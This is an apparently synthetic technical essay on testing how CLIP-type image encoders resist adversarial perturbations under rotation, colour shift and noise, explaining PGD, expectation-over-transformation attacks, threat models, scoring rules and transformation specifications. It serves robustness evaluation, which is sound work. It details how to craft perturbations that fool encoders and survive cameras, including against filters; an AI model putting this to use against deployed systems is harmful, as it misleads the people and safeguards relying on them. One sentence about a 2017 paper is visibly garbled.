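# Measuring the adversarial robustness of CLIP-type models under rotation, colour shift and noise

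## CLIP models, adversarial images and how a camera changes them

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method of training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that a picture and a sentence describing it produce similar outputs. OpenAI published it in 2021, and other groups have since trained many similar models. These models can sort photographs into categories their developers never prepared them for, and engineers build them into search tools, object detectors and chatbots that accept pictures. They are also easy to mislead, because anyone who has a model's weights can compute a tiny, nearly invisible change to a photograph's pixels that makes the model match it to the wrong text. Rotating the picture, shifting its colours or adding camera noise often disrupts this change, and the model may then give the right answer again. Researchers measuring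 robustness have to determine whether it did so because it is robust or only because the attacker did not plan for the camera.

### From an image to a label

A CLIP-type model has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and both vectors have the same number of entries. The model compares an image with a text by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors after both are scaled to length one. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original models on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones.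 They altered the training images only by random square cropping, so any tolerance CLIP has for tilted or discoloured pictures presumably comes from the variety of the photographs.

To classify a photograph, one writes a sentence for each candidate class ("A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a cat."), runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no training on those classes. On ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 object classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy by using the "A photo of a" sentence instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the text vectors of 80 different sentences per class.

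The similarities themselves usually lie close together, so the model multiplies them by a learned factor before it turns them into probabilities. The literature calls this the temperature. Radford and colleagues capped the factor at 100, and some papers write the same thing as a division by 0.01. With similarities s₁, s₂, … the probability of class k is then the softmax

p_k = exp(100·s_k) / Σ_j exp(100·s_j).

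Suppose a photograph of a dog gives the similarities in the second column below. The last two columns show what happens if an attacker lowers the dog similarity by 0.02 and raises the cat similarity by 0.02.

| Text | Similarity | Probability | Similarity after attack | Probability after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.27 | 95.2% | 0.25 | 26.9% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.26 | 73.1% |
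| A photo of a car. | 0.18 | 0.01% | 0.18 | 0.02% |

Without the factor of 100, the original three probabilities would be 34.7%, 33.6% and 31.7%. The factor never changes which class has the highest probability, so it doesn't affect accuracy. But it does change the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and an attacker computes the perturbation by following the gradient of that loss.

Once the list of classes is fixed, the text vectors no longer change. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the image encoder and these fixed vectors then form an ordinary image classifier. Every attack developed for ordinary classifiers therefore applies to it directly.

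### Who uses these encoders, and which ones

Most users take a published CLIP encoder as it is. *AGC* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes widespread deployment of public checkpoints (files of trained weights) without retraining. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) lists zero-shot classification, retrieval, object detection and segmentation among CLIP's uses. Larger models also use the encoder. For example, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open systems that answer questions about pictures, each connect CLIP's frozen image encoder to a language model.

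Models that use the same encoder also have its weaknesses in common. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images against OpenFlamingo and gave them to LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same encoder. LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on the adversarial ones.

Most of the models a tester will meet belong to three families. OpenAI's original models have names such as ViT-B/32, which means a vision transformer of "base" size that cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. ViT-L/14 is larger and uses smaller patches. The OpenCLIP series uses the same training method on public datasets such as LAION-2B and DataComp-1B. Google's SigLIP is trained to predict whether each image–text pair matches, instead of comparing pairs across a whole batch, but at test time one still picks the text most similar to the image. Researchers have also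 made adversarially fine-tuned encoders by training existing ones further on attacked images.

Robustness researchers still often test the oldest of these models. Li and colleagues ran their 2026 tests on OpenAI's 2021 checkpoints, as did Kim and Um (2026) in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*. Malik and colleagues, however, mainly used a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

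An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an image x, with true label y, so that the model assigns x + δ to a class other than y. A budget, ε, limits the size of δ, because otherwise the attacker could replace the image with a different picture. The usual measure of size is the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each red, green and blue value of each pixel by up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file. Some authors, including Kim and Um, write this budget as 4.

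The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can differ greatly because L∞ does not depend on how many values change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of most CLIP models, has 150,528 values. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 4/255 has an L2 norm of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1.

How visible is that? Schlarmann and colleagues describe perturbations of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and think a user could notice 4/255 when looking closely.

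An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows about the model as well as on the perturbation budget. White-box attackers have the model's weights and can compute gradients, while black-box attackers must either submit images and observe the outputs or compute a perturbation on a substitute model and transfer it. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested all three approaches in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, using CLIP ViT-B/32, 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 8/255. Multi-step white-box attacks reduced accuracy to 0%. Two query-only attacks reduced it to about 41%, and perturbations from a substitute model left it at 61% to 63%, slightly below the model's clean accuracy of 63.4% on ImageNet. The white-box figure is the relevant one for a public checkpoint because anyone can download the weights.

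### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference method. It repeats one update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) ).

Here L is the loss for the true label y, and the gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise that loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the step size α in that direction. Π then clips each value to within the budget ε of the original. For example, if a pixel value is originally 120, with ε = 4 and α = 1, and the attack starts at 122, a gradient that stays positive moves the value to 123 and then to the limit of 124, where it stays. Implementations also clip to the valid range of pixel values.

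Using the sign makes sense under an L∞ budget because the budget limits the change to each value separately. To a first approximation, the attacker gains most by changing every value by the full amount, in whichever direction helps. One such step with α = ε is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In tests by Wang and colleagues, it left CLIP ViT-B/32 with 10.2% accuracy, against 0% for the repeated version. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were all close together. They took this as evidence that attacks relying on gradients alone would rarely do much better. Their networks were small by present standards, and they tested only handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the attack still needs to be checked on CLIP.

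Undefended CLIP has almost no resistance to PGD. Using 100 steps at 4/255, Kim and Um reduced ViT-B/32's average accuracy over ten datasets from 58.9% to 0.0%, and its ImageNet accuracy from 62.2% to 0.0%. Li and colleagues report a fall from 57.4% to 0.0% on eight datasets for the same model. Larger models and different training data do not help much. Malik and colleagues report a fall from 76.1% to 0.01% for a DataComp ViT-L/14, and Schlarmann and colleagues measured 0.0% on ImageNet for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with half the perturbation size.

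A budget of 4/255 is far more than most of these attacks need. Wang and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would change each answer, and for ViT-B/32 the median was about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly a quarter of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. A budget of 4/255 is about sixteen times as large, and the attacker can use the surplus to help the perturbation survive later changes to the image.

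### What rotation, colour shift and noise do to a perturbation

Early work on printed attacks gave some reason for optimism. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, as the title of a 2017 paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017),

 has it, was the verdict after experiments in which a change in the distance between camera and picture severely disrupted most attacks. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, likewise start from the observation that standard perturbations often fail after small changes of angle or light, or with camera noise. The reasons differ from one transformation to the next, and simple arithmetic explains a good part of them.

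Rotating an image requires resampling it. The new pixels fall between the old ones, so each new value is a weighted average of its old neighbours. If a perturbation alternates between +4 and −4 from one pixel to the next, a half-pixel shift averages each +4 with a −4, which gives zero and erases the perturbation. Smoother patterns lose much less. Averaging two neighbours multiplies the height of a wave that repeats every λ pixels by cos(π/λ), so a wave of 4 pixels keeps 71% of its height and one of 16 pixels keeps 98%. The photograph stays recognisable for the same reason, since the features that identify a dog, for example, are mostly much coarser than two pixels.

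A real rotation mixes these cases. Rotating a 224-pixel image by one degree leaves the centre in place but moves the middle of each edge by about two pixels, so the offset takes every fractional value in between. Where the offset is exactly one pixel, the alternating pattern keeps its strength, but its pluses and minuses swap places on the encoder's fixed grid of patches. Even a smooth perturbation therefore reaches the encoder in a different position from the one the attacker computed it for.

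Colour shifts disrupt the perturbation less. Multiplying contrast by 0.8 shrinks a change of 4/255 to 3.2/255, but it also shrinks the differences within the photograph by the same factor, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the picture. Adding a constant to the brightness leaves the perturbation unchanged, except where clipping at pure black or white cuts it off.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how often changes to an image undo an attack, using 1,000 ImageNet images and Inception v3, a conventional classifier. Changing brightness or contrast restored the right answer for fewer than 5% of successful attacks with two of their attack methods, and for fewer than 20% with the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for up to 80–90% of successful attacks that used many steps. The one-step attack was the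 hardest to undo. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler perturbations, which a transformation destroys more easily, so an attack that is stronger on the original image can be less effective once the image is photographed.

Unlike the other transformations, noise does not remove any of the perturbation. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a 224 by 224 colour image has an L2 norm of about 0.02 × √150,528 ≈ 7.8, while a 4/255 perturbation can reach at most 6.1. The noise is larger but does no more damage than the attack, because its direction is random. Along any direction fixed in advance, including the attacker's, the noise typically amounts to only 0.02, about 300 times less than the attack's 6.1. The attacker's 150,528 small changes all push the loss the same way, while the effects of the noise on the loss mostly cancel out.

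In Kim and Um's tests on five further datasets, a random-noise baseline lowered ViT-B/32's average accuracy on clean images only from 67.1% to 65.9%. Accuracy on attacked images was still only 0.04% with this baseline.

When Malik and colleagues added stronger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.12, to their attacked images, accuracy rose from 0.01% to 60.4%. Noise of this strength still cancels almost none of the perturbation, so the cause must lie in how the encoder responds. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, had noticed that small random noise moves the vectors of attacked images less than those of clean ones, an effect they call false stability. Malik and colleagues found that strong noise moves the vectors of attacked images more than those of clean ones, as do strong colour and geometric changes. They suggest that PGD puts the image vector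 in a small pocket, and that only a strong change pushes it out. This is an interpretation, but the difference between attacked and clean images largely disappears in adversarially trained encoders, as it should if such training removes the pockets.

CLIP's vectors for ordinary images, meanwhile, stay fairly stable under flips, rotations and colour changes, according to work cited by *ATAC* (2025). Many test-time defences exploit this contrast by transforming the incoming image and classifying the result. Li and colleagues measured how far different transformations move an attacked image's vector back towards the correct text. Random changes of perspective moved it furthest on all three CLIP models they tried.

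In all of these recoveries, the attacker had computed the perturbation for the untransformed image. An attacker who expects a rotation can use the perturbation budget for smooth patterns instead of alternating ones. Athalye and colleagues automated the search for patterns that last with expectation over transformation (EOT), which computes the perturbation against the average loss over many random transformations. A model that recovers from plain PGD when the image is rotated by five degrees may still fail completely against a perturbation computed with EOT.

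## Deciding what the robustness score means

The same model can score well against plain PGD on rotated images and badly against EOT, and both scores are correct because they measure robustness to different attackers. The tester therefore has to decide who the attacker is and what counts as success before running any attack. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ranks models only when the task, norm, budget, attack settings, test images and scoring rule are the same for all of them. With random transformations, the tester must also decide who controls the transformation and whether the budget applies before or after it.

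### Who controls the transformation

Let t be a transformation drawn from T, and let L(x, y) be the model's loss on image x with true label y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε, and the encoder receives t(x + δ).

The weakest attacker ignores the transformation and looks for the δ that does most damage to the untransformed image:

δ = argmax L(x + δ, y).

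This is plain PGD. Kurakin and colleagues took this approach when they printed adversarial images without adapting them to the camera, and presented their success rate as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, also uses perturbations that ignore transformations. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels cut the attack's success rate to between 3.2% and 60.9%, but also removed most of their detail. *RAID* notes that a real attacker would probably tailor a stronger attack to the detector.

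A better-prepared attacker knows T but not which draw will occur. Someone who puts up a poster knows roughly how people hold their phones, but not how the next passer-by will. One perturbation then has to work for the whole range, so the attacker maximises the average loss over draws, as EOT does:

δ = argmax E_{t∼T} [ L(t(x + δ), y) ].

This is the natural default for images that reach the model through a camera.

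Someone who uploads a file can go further and choose the rotation and colours too:

(δ, t) = argmax L(t(x + δ), y), over every t that T allows.

The choice of t alone can lower accuracy a lot. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested a conventional network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 24 pixels, with no adversarial changes to pixel values. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 63.4% with one random transformation per image, and to 31.4% with the worst of 775 in a grid. Following the gradient of the loss for 200 steps left accuracy at 63.1%, barely lower than with a single random transformation. The tester should therefore search for t by sampling or with a grid, even when using gradients to find δ.

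If T includes "no change", accuracy against this attacker can't be higher than accuracy under ordinary PGD. An undefended CLIP encoder's accuracy under ordinary PGD is about zero, so the test is only informative for encoders that already resist PGD.

Finally, the defender may draw the transformation. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, study systems that transform each incoming image n times and average the resulting class probabilities:

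g(x) = (1/n) · [ p(t₁(x)) + … + p(tₙ(x)) ].

Here p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x, and the attacker looks for the δ that maximises the loss of g(x + δ). Kim and Um's CLIP defence also samples several views of each image, altered in ways such as colour jitter, blur and noise.

Accuracy on single draws does not predict how such a system performs, because combining draws amplifies small majorities. Suppose a model is right on 60% of draws for an attacked image and gives the same wrong answer on the rest. A majority vote over 101 draws is right about 98% of the time, but if the model is right on only 40% of draws, the vote is right about 2% of the time. The defender's transformation can also add to the camera's. Engstrom and colleagues point out that if an attacker rotates an image by 30 degrees and the defence rotates it by up to 15 more, the network may have to classify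 it at 45 degrees.

### Where the budget applies

In all the formulas above, the attacker changes the image before the transformation is applied. This order suits a printed picture or an edited file. In the alternative, t(x) + δ, the attacker changes the photograph after the camera has taken it, as malicious software on a phone could. If that attacker can see the photograph, the transformation offers no protection, and the test reduces to ordinary PGD on a set of rotated and recoloured pictures.

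In a mixed version, the attacker acts before the transformation but the tester measures the change after it. Athalye and colleagues limit the expected distance between t(x + δ) and t(x), using a colour space in which distances roughly match what people perceive. This was reasonable because some of their attacks changed the surface pattern of a three-dimensional object, and what matters there is how different the object looks from the camera's position.

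For flat images, the two ways of measuring often agree more closely than one might expect. Rotation with linear interpolation only averages neighbouring values, so a perturbation of at most 4/255 stays within that limit. Bicubic interpolation uses some negative weights and can exceed it slightly. Adding the same noise to the clean and attacked images leaves their difference unchanged, except where values are clipped. Raising the contrast by a quarter, however, turns a change of 4/255 into one of 5/255.

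Resolution also matters, especially for L2 budgets. An 896-pixel square image has 16 times as many values as the 224-pixel version the encoder receives, so changing every value by the same amount gives four times the L2 norm. The simplest rule is to state the budget for the image the attacker edits and give that image's size.

### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label y′, so the attacker minimises the loss for y′ instead of maximising the loss for the correct label y. The success rates can differ a lot even for the same images. Athalye and colleagues altered a 3D-printed baseball so that it would be classified as an espresso. The classifier labelled 59 of 100 photographs of it "espresso", gave 31 some other wrong label and labelled 10 correctly. The success rate is 59% if the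 attack is scored as targeted and 90% if it is scored as untargeted.

Untargeted attacks are the usual choice for classification because robust accuracy counts every error, even trivial ones. Kurakin and colleagues worried that an attack on ImageNet might merely turn one breed of sled dog into another, so they also targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. With CLIP, the tester chooses the class list, and a list full of near-synonyms makes an untargeted attack very easy.

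*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) scores retrieval by recall at 5, which for image search is how often the right image is among the five most similar to a caption. An attacker may want to hide an image from searches that should find it (an untargeted attack) or make it appear for an unrelated query (a targeted attack). Counting the top five also makes photographing a printed image look more protective against attacks. In one experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, it undid 40.4% of successful attacks when only the top answer counted, and 69.4% when the right label only had to return to the top five.

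Often the attacker does not know the captions or classes at all, for example when a company will use the encoder to index pictures for future searches. The attacker can then aim at the image vector v directly, without labels:

δ = argmax E_{t∼T} [ 1 − cos( v(t(x + δ)), v(t(x)) ) ].

The comparison is with v(t(x)) because comparing with v(x) would credit the attacker with movement that the transformation t caused. At δ = 0 the two vectors are identical and the gradient is zero, so PGD never moves unless it starts from a random point. Even a large movement of the vector may not change which text is nearest. A label-free attack therefore suits an encoder whose later use is unknown, but attacking the labels is better when the tester has a definite class list.

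A filter can only block or allow a picture, so causing any wrong answer is the same as causing a specific one. But the two possible errors, allowing a forbidden picture and blocking an acceptable one, have very different consequences. If the concern is forbidden pictures getting through, the tester should attack and score only pictures that the filter ought to block, and test false alarms separately.

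### Three scores from the same draws

Suppose the tester has computed a perturbation for each image and now applies many test draws to it. Let r be the share of draws on which the model classifies that attacked image correctly. Each image has its own r, and the scores differ in how they combine these values:

- mean accuracy is the average of r over all images;
- the reliably fooled share is the proportion of images with r ≤ 0.1, meaning that the attack works in at least 90% of draws;
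- worst-of-k accuracy is the proportion of images that the model gets right in all of k draws. With independent draws its expected value is the average of rᵏ.

Suppose the attack has a 0.5 chance of success against encoder A on every image at every draw, while against encoder B it always succeeds on half the images and always fails on the other half.

| Score | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
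| Mean accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Images fooled in at least 90% of draws | 0% | 50% |
| Worst-of-2 accuracy | 25% | 50% |
| Worst-of-10 accuracy | 0.1% | 50% |

For a mean accuracy m, worst-of-k accuracy always lies between mᵏ and m. It equals mᵏ when r is the same for every image, as with A, and m when each image is always classified correctly or always misclassified, as with B. Calculating one score from the other requires knowing how r varies between images.

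The rotation experiment by Engstrom and colleagues suggests that real models are closer to B. If every image had had the same 63.4% chance of surviving a random transformation, worst-of-10 accuracy would have been about 1%. They measured 47.8%, so the failures must have been concentrated in particular images. Athalye and colleagues found a similar spread for 1,000 unattacked images under random transformations, with a mean accuracy of 70.0% and a standard deviation of 36.4 points between images. The standard deviation would be 0 if every image had the same accuracy and about 46 if each image were either always or never classified correctly. Neither result involves attacked images or CLIP, so the tester should plot r for the attack at hand.

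The 90% threshold needs more draws than the mean does. With only ten draws per image, about 1% of A's images would reach nine failures by chance. Athalye and colleagues used 100 fresh draws when they applied a 90% threshold to choose between candidate attacks on three-dimensional objects.

Some papers instead set a threshold on how often the model is right. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines ProbAcc(ρ) as the share of images that the model gets right in at least 1 − ρ of draws. ProbAcc(0.1) and the reliably fooled share can add up to less than 100%, because images with r between 0.1 and 0.9 count towards neither. All of A's images are in this range.

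More importantly, they replace the attacker with random noise drawn within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, their training method reached 91.45% on ProbAcc(0.1), against 83.18% for a network trained on PGD images. Under an actual PGD attack, their method scored 0.71% and the PGD-trained network 47.07%. A more recent training method, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), also improves the random-noise score but does slightly worse under PGD. So a claim of "probabilistic robustness" in a paper's abstract may give no information about performance on attacked images.

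The choice of images to count can also reverse a ranking. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes its noise scores only over images that the model classified correctly before noise was added, on the grounds that staying wrong is not robustness. By this measure, a standard network scored 97.64% on CIFAR-10 and one trained with adversarial logit pairing scored 99.27%. But the standard network had classified 94.85% of the clean images correctly, and the other only 73.98%. As a share of all images, their scores are therefore about 92.6% and 73.4%, which reverses the ranking. For the comparison of encoders, it is safer to count every test image, or to keep only the images that every model classifies correctly, as Wang, Luo and colleagues did for their PGD tests.

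### Matching the score to the use

Mean accuracy is the chance of a right answer for a random image under a random perturbation. It suits a system that takes one photograph and acts on it, such as an app that identifies plants.

For video, worst-of-k accuracy is the right score if one misread frame is enough to cause harm. If the attacker must go unrecognised throughout, for instance to pass a filter that samples several frames, the reliably fooled share is more relevant. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) tested ordinary classifiers on video without any attack, after reviewers had removed frames that looked noticeably different from their neighbours. A typical ImageNet-trained model scored 67.5% on single frames and 52.5% on the worst frame within ten frames either side. Successive frames are not independent draws because they share much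 of their angle and lighting, so a simulation should draw a starting position and then vary it gradually.

Repeated uploads favour the attacker most, who needs to succeed only once. If a model classifies an image correctly nine times in ten, it has only a 35% chance of doing so on ten attempts in a row. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, using a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They compared fresh noise at every attempt with noise that stayed the same. As the attacker kept resubmitting the same image, the defence with fresh noise became less robust than the one with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote.

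Uploading the same file repeatedly only helps an attacker if the service processes it differently between attempts. Otherwise the service returns the same answer each time, and worst-of-k accuracy is no lower than accuracy on one attempt. An attacker who rotates the file before each upload is choosing the transformation, and the tester should model that choice instead.

### Four numbers

Whichever score the tester chooses, one figure for attacked and transformed images is not enough, because the camera causes errors of its own. The minimum is four accuracies: clean images without transformations (C) and with them (C_T), and attacked images without transformations (R) and with them (R_T). Then

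- damage by the camera alone = C − C_T;
- damage by the attacker without the camera = C − R;
- damage by the attacker through the camera = C_T − R_T;
- interaction = (C − R) − (C_T − R_T).

The interaction is the part of the attacker's damage that disappears when the image passes through the camera. Kurakin and colleagues measured all four accuracies for printed pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each row below comes from a separate random sample of 102 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

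| Attack | C | C_T | R | R_T | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, untargeted | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 5.6 points |
| Many steps, aimed at the least likely class | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 67.3 points |

Without the camera, the many-step attack is far stronger than the one-step attack. Through the camera, it lowers the model's accuracy by only 11.1 points, against 43.4 for the one-step attack. A reader who saw only the resulting 60.0% accuracy might compare it with the clean 79.4% and attribute the whole 19.4-point drop to the attack, although the camera alone accounts for 8.3 points of it.

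A large interaction can mean that the transformations really protect the model, or only that the attacker did not plan for them. The 67.3 points in the second row could reflect either, because that attack did not account for the camera. When Engstrom and colleagues combined PGD with rotations and shifts on conventional networks, the total damage was roughly the sum of the two kinds, so the interaction was small. To measure protection against a prepared attacker, the tester should compute the perturbation separately for each condition, using plain PGD for R and the average loss over draws for R_T. Reusing one perturbation for both measures only how well that perturbation survives the transformations.

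The interaction can be misleading for undefended CLIP, because R is already zero and accuracy can't fall any lower. Suppose C is 60%, C_T is 50% and the camera doesn't weaken the attack at all, so R_T is also zero. The formula still gives an interaction of 10 points, all of which comes from the camera lowering clean accuracy. When R is zero, R_T is a better guide to how much protection the camera gives.

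Published tables often report only two of the four accuracies needed. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) lists clean accuracy (C) and PGD accuracy (R) for CLIP and its defences on 16 datasets. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests CLIP variants under rotation, colour shift and noise without an attacker, which corresponds to C and C_T. Combining the two papers' results would still leave R_T unknown, and the other three values don't determine it because the attack and the transformation interact.

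Kurakin and colleagues also report a "destruction rate", the share of successful attacks that a transformation undoes. For the one-step attack in the table, the rate was 12.5%, yet accuracy on attacked images rose only from 36.3% to 36.4%. Presumably photographing the images lost about as many correct answers as it restored, and the destruction rate counts only the restored ones.

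## Choosing the ranges of rotation, colour shift and noise

Both C_T and R_T depend on T, the distribution from which the tester draws transformations. A slightly careless snapshot is tilted by a few degrees. A tilt of 30 degrees is rare, and rotating an image that far leaves the corners of the frame empty. No T has become standard for CLIP-type models, so two papers that report accuracy under "rotation and noise" may have tested very different transformations.

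### Ranges in published work

The table below compares seven distributions, which differ partly because they serve different purposes. *ATAC* and Kim and Um transform incoming images as part of a defence. Athalye and colleagues used transformations to compute attacks, as did *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019), which worked with 32-pixel images. Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, measured how far transformations move CLIP's image vectors. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models, including CLIP, on random changes.

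Noise and added brightness are measured on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Hue shifts are given as angles on the colour circle, assuming the usual software convention that a shift of 1 is a full turn.

| Source | Rotation | Brightness and contrast | Colour | Noise (standard deviation) | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ATAC* | fixed at ±15° and ±30° | – | – | – | horizontal flip |
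| Kim and Um | up to 5° | ±0.08 | hue ±7°, saturation ±0.08 | up to 0.02 | shift up to 4%, scale ±8%, blur of 0.5–1.2 |
| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | ±22.5° | adds up to ±0.05 | – | 0–0.1 | scale 0.9–1.4, any shift within bounds |
| Athalye and colleagues, printed objects | any | adds up to ±0.15, multiplies by 0.5–2.0 | each channel ×0.7–1.3 and ±0.15 | 0–0.1 | camera distance, background |
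| *Min-Max Optimization* | fixed at 30°, or random within ±10° | brightness 0.1, gamma 1.3 | – | – | flips, crop to 60–100% |
| Dahal and colleagues | up to 15° | ±0.2 | hue ±72°, saturation ±0.2 | 0.44–0.88 | blur, perspective, missing blocks |
| Zimmerli and colleagues | – | contrast ×0.1–1.9, brightness ±0.7 | hue ±180°, saturation ×0.1–1.9 | – | one property at a time |

The weakest noise that Dahal and colleagues use is 22 times the strongest that Kim and Um use. Zimmerli and colleagues allow hue shifts of any size around the colour wheel, so a red object can become cyan.

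The probability of applying each change matters as well as its range. Kim and Um apply the geometric change to every view, but apply blur, noise and colour jitter with a probability of 0.5 each, so one draw in eight contains none of the three.

### Writing T down

Another laboratory can't reproduce a transformation from its name and range alone. Zimmerli and colleagues give their brightness change as I′ = I + b, with b between 0.3 and 1.7. As written, this formula would turn half of the pictures completely white, because any b above 1 pushes every pixel past the maximum. Yet four CLIP models lost only 9% to 15% of their correct answers, so the code must have done something else. It may have added b − 1, as the table above assumes, or multiplied by b. For a dark pixel of 0.2 and b = 1.7, adding b − 1 gives 0.9 and multiplying by b gives 0.34.

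"Contrast" also has more than one definition. Zimmerli and colleagues multiply every pixel value by the contrast factor, which some software calls a brightness change. Other software uses the factor to scale each value's distance from the image's mean. With a factor of 0.5, a pixel of 0.8 in an image with mean 0.5 becomes 0.4 under the first definition and 0.65 under the second.

A usable specification lists the steps in order and gives a formula for each. The order below roughly follows what happens to an image in the camera and afterwards. In the formulas, x is a pixel value.

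| Step | Formula | What to state besides range and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, shift, scale | value at point p = x at point A⁻¹p, for one matrix A | interpolation, border filling, image size |
| Blur | Gaussian-weighted average of neighbours, width σ | σ in pixels and the image size |
| Noise | x + n, where n has variance a·x + b | linear or file values, separate or shared across channels |
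| White balance | each colour channel times its own gain | linear or file values |
| Contrast and brightness | c·(x − m) + m + d | whether m is the image's mean or a fixed grey |
| Saturation | y + s·(x − y), where y is the grey version | how the three channels combine into y |
| Hue | turn by h degrees | colour space |
| Rescaling | resize to the encoder's input | filter, and whether it smooths before shrinking |
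| JPEG | compress and decompress | quality, colour subsampling, software |

The matrix A should combine rotation, shift and scale so that the software interpolates only once, because every extra interpolation weakens the perturbation. For example, two successive half-pixel shifts halve the amplitude of a wave that repeats every four pixels, while a single one-pixel shift preserves it.

Rotation also leaves empty corners, which cover about 4% of a square frame at 5 degrees, 10% at 15 degrees and 15% at 30 degrees. The tester can fill them with black, which contains no perturbation, or with a mirror image, which adds extra copies of whatever lay near the edge. Rotating a larger photograph and then cropping it avoids both. For a 224-pixel square and rotations up to 30 degrees, the source has to be at least 306 pixels wide.

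The order in which blur and noise are applied greatly changes the result. A blur with σ = 1.2 pixels removes about three quarters of any noise already in the image but has no effect on noise added later. In a camera, the lens blurs the picture before the sensor adds noise. σ also depends on resolution, so 1.2 pixels in a 224-pixel image corresponds to 4.8 pixels in an 896-pixel image.

The evaluation also needs a rule for when to clip pixel values to the valid range. Suppose one step multiplies a pixel value of 0.9 by 1.3 and the next multiplies the result by 0.5. Clipping after every step gives 0.5, while clipping only at the end gives 0.585.

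Kim and Um's description is among the more complete. It gives ranges and probabilities for every change but omits interpolation, border filling and clipping. It is safest to publish the sampled parameters for every test image along with the code, because the same random seed can produce different draws in another version of a library.

### Noise and colour as a camera produces them

Most of these papers add Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere in the image. In a real sensor, a pixel's count of N photons varies by about √N from one shot to the next. If white corresponds to 2,500 photons, the noise in white areas is 50 photons, or 0.02 of the full range. In an area with 4% as much light, it is 10 photons, or 0.004.

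These figures are for the sensor's linear measurements. Ordinary image files store brightness on a compressed scale (roughly the linear value to the power 1/2.2), which stretches the dark end. After this conversion, the noise is about 0.009 in the white area and 0.011 in the dark one, so constant Gaussian noise on file values is a fair approximation for a well-lit photograph. In dim light, the electronics also add noise, mostly visible in the shadows. The tester should then apply the table's signal-dependent formula to linear values, with a for photon noise and b for electronic noise.

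The realistic colour error is a wrong white balance, which multiplies red, green and blue by different factors, so a grey wall turns orange or blue. A hue shift, which cameras rarely produce, leaves greys unchanged and rotates every other colour around the colour wheel, so a shift of 60 degrees turns a red apple yellow. Athalye and colleagues scale each channel separately, which is closer to a white-balance error, although they did this to allow for inaccurate colour printing.

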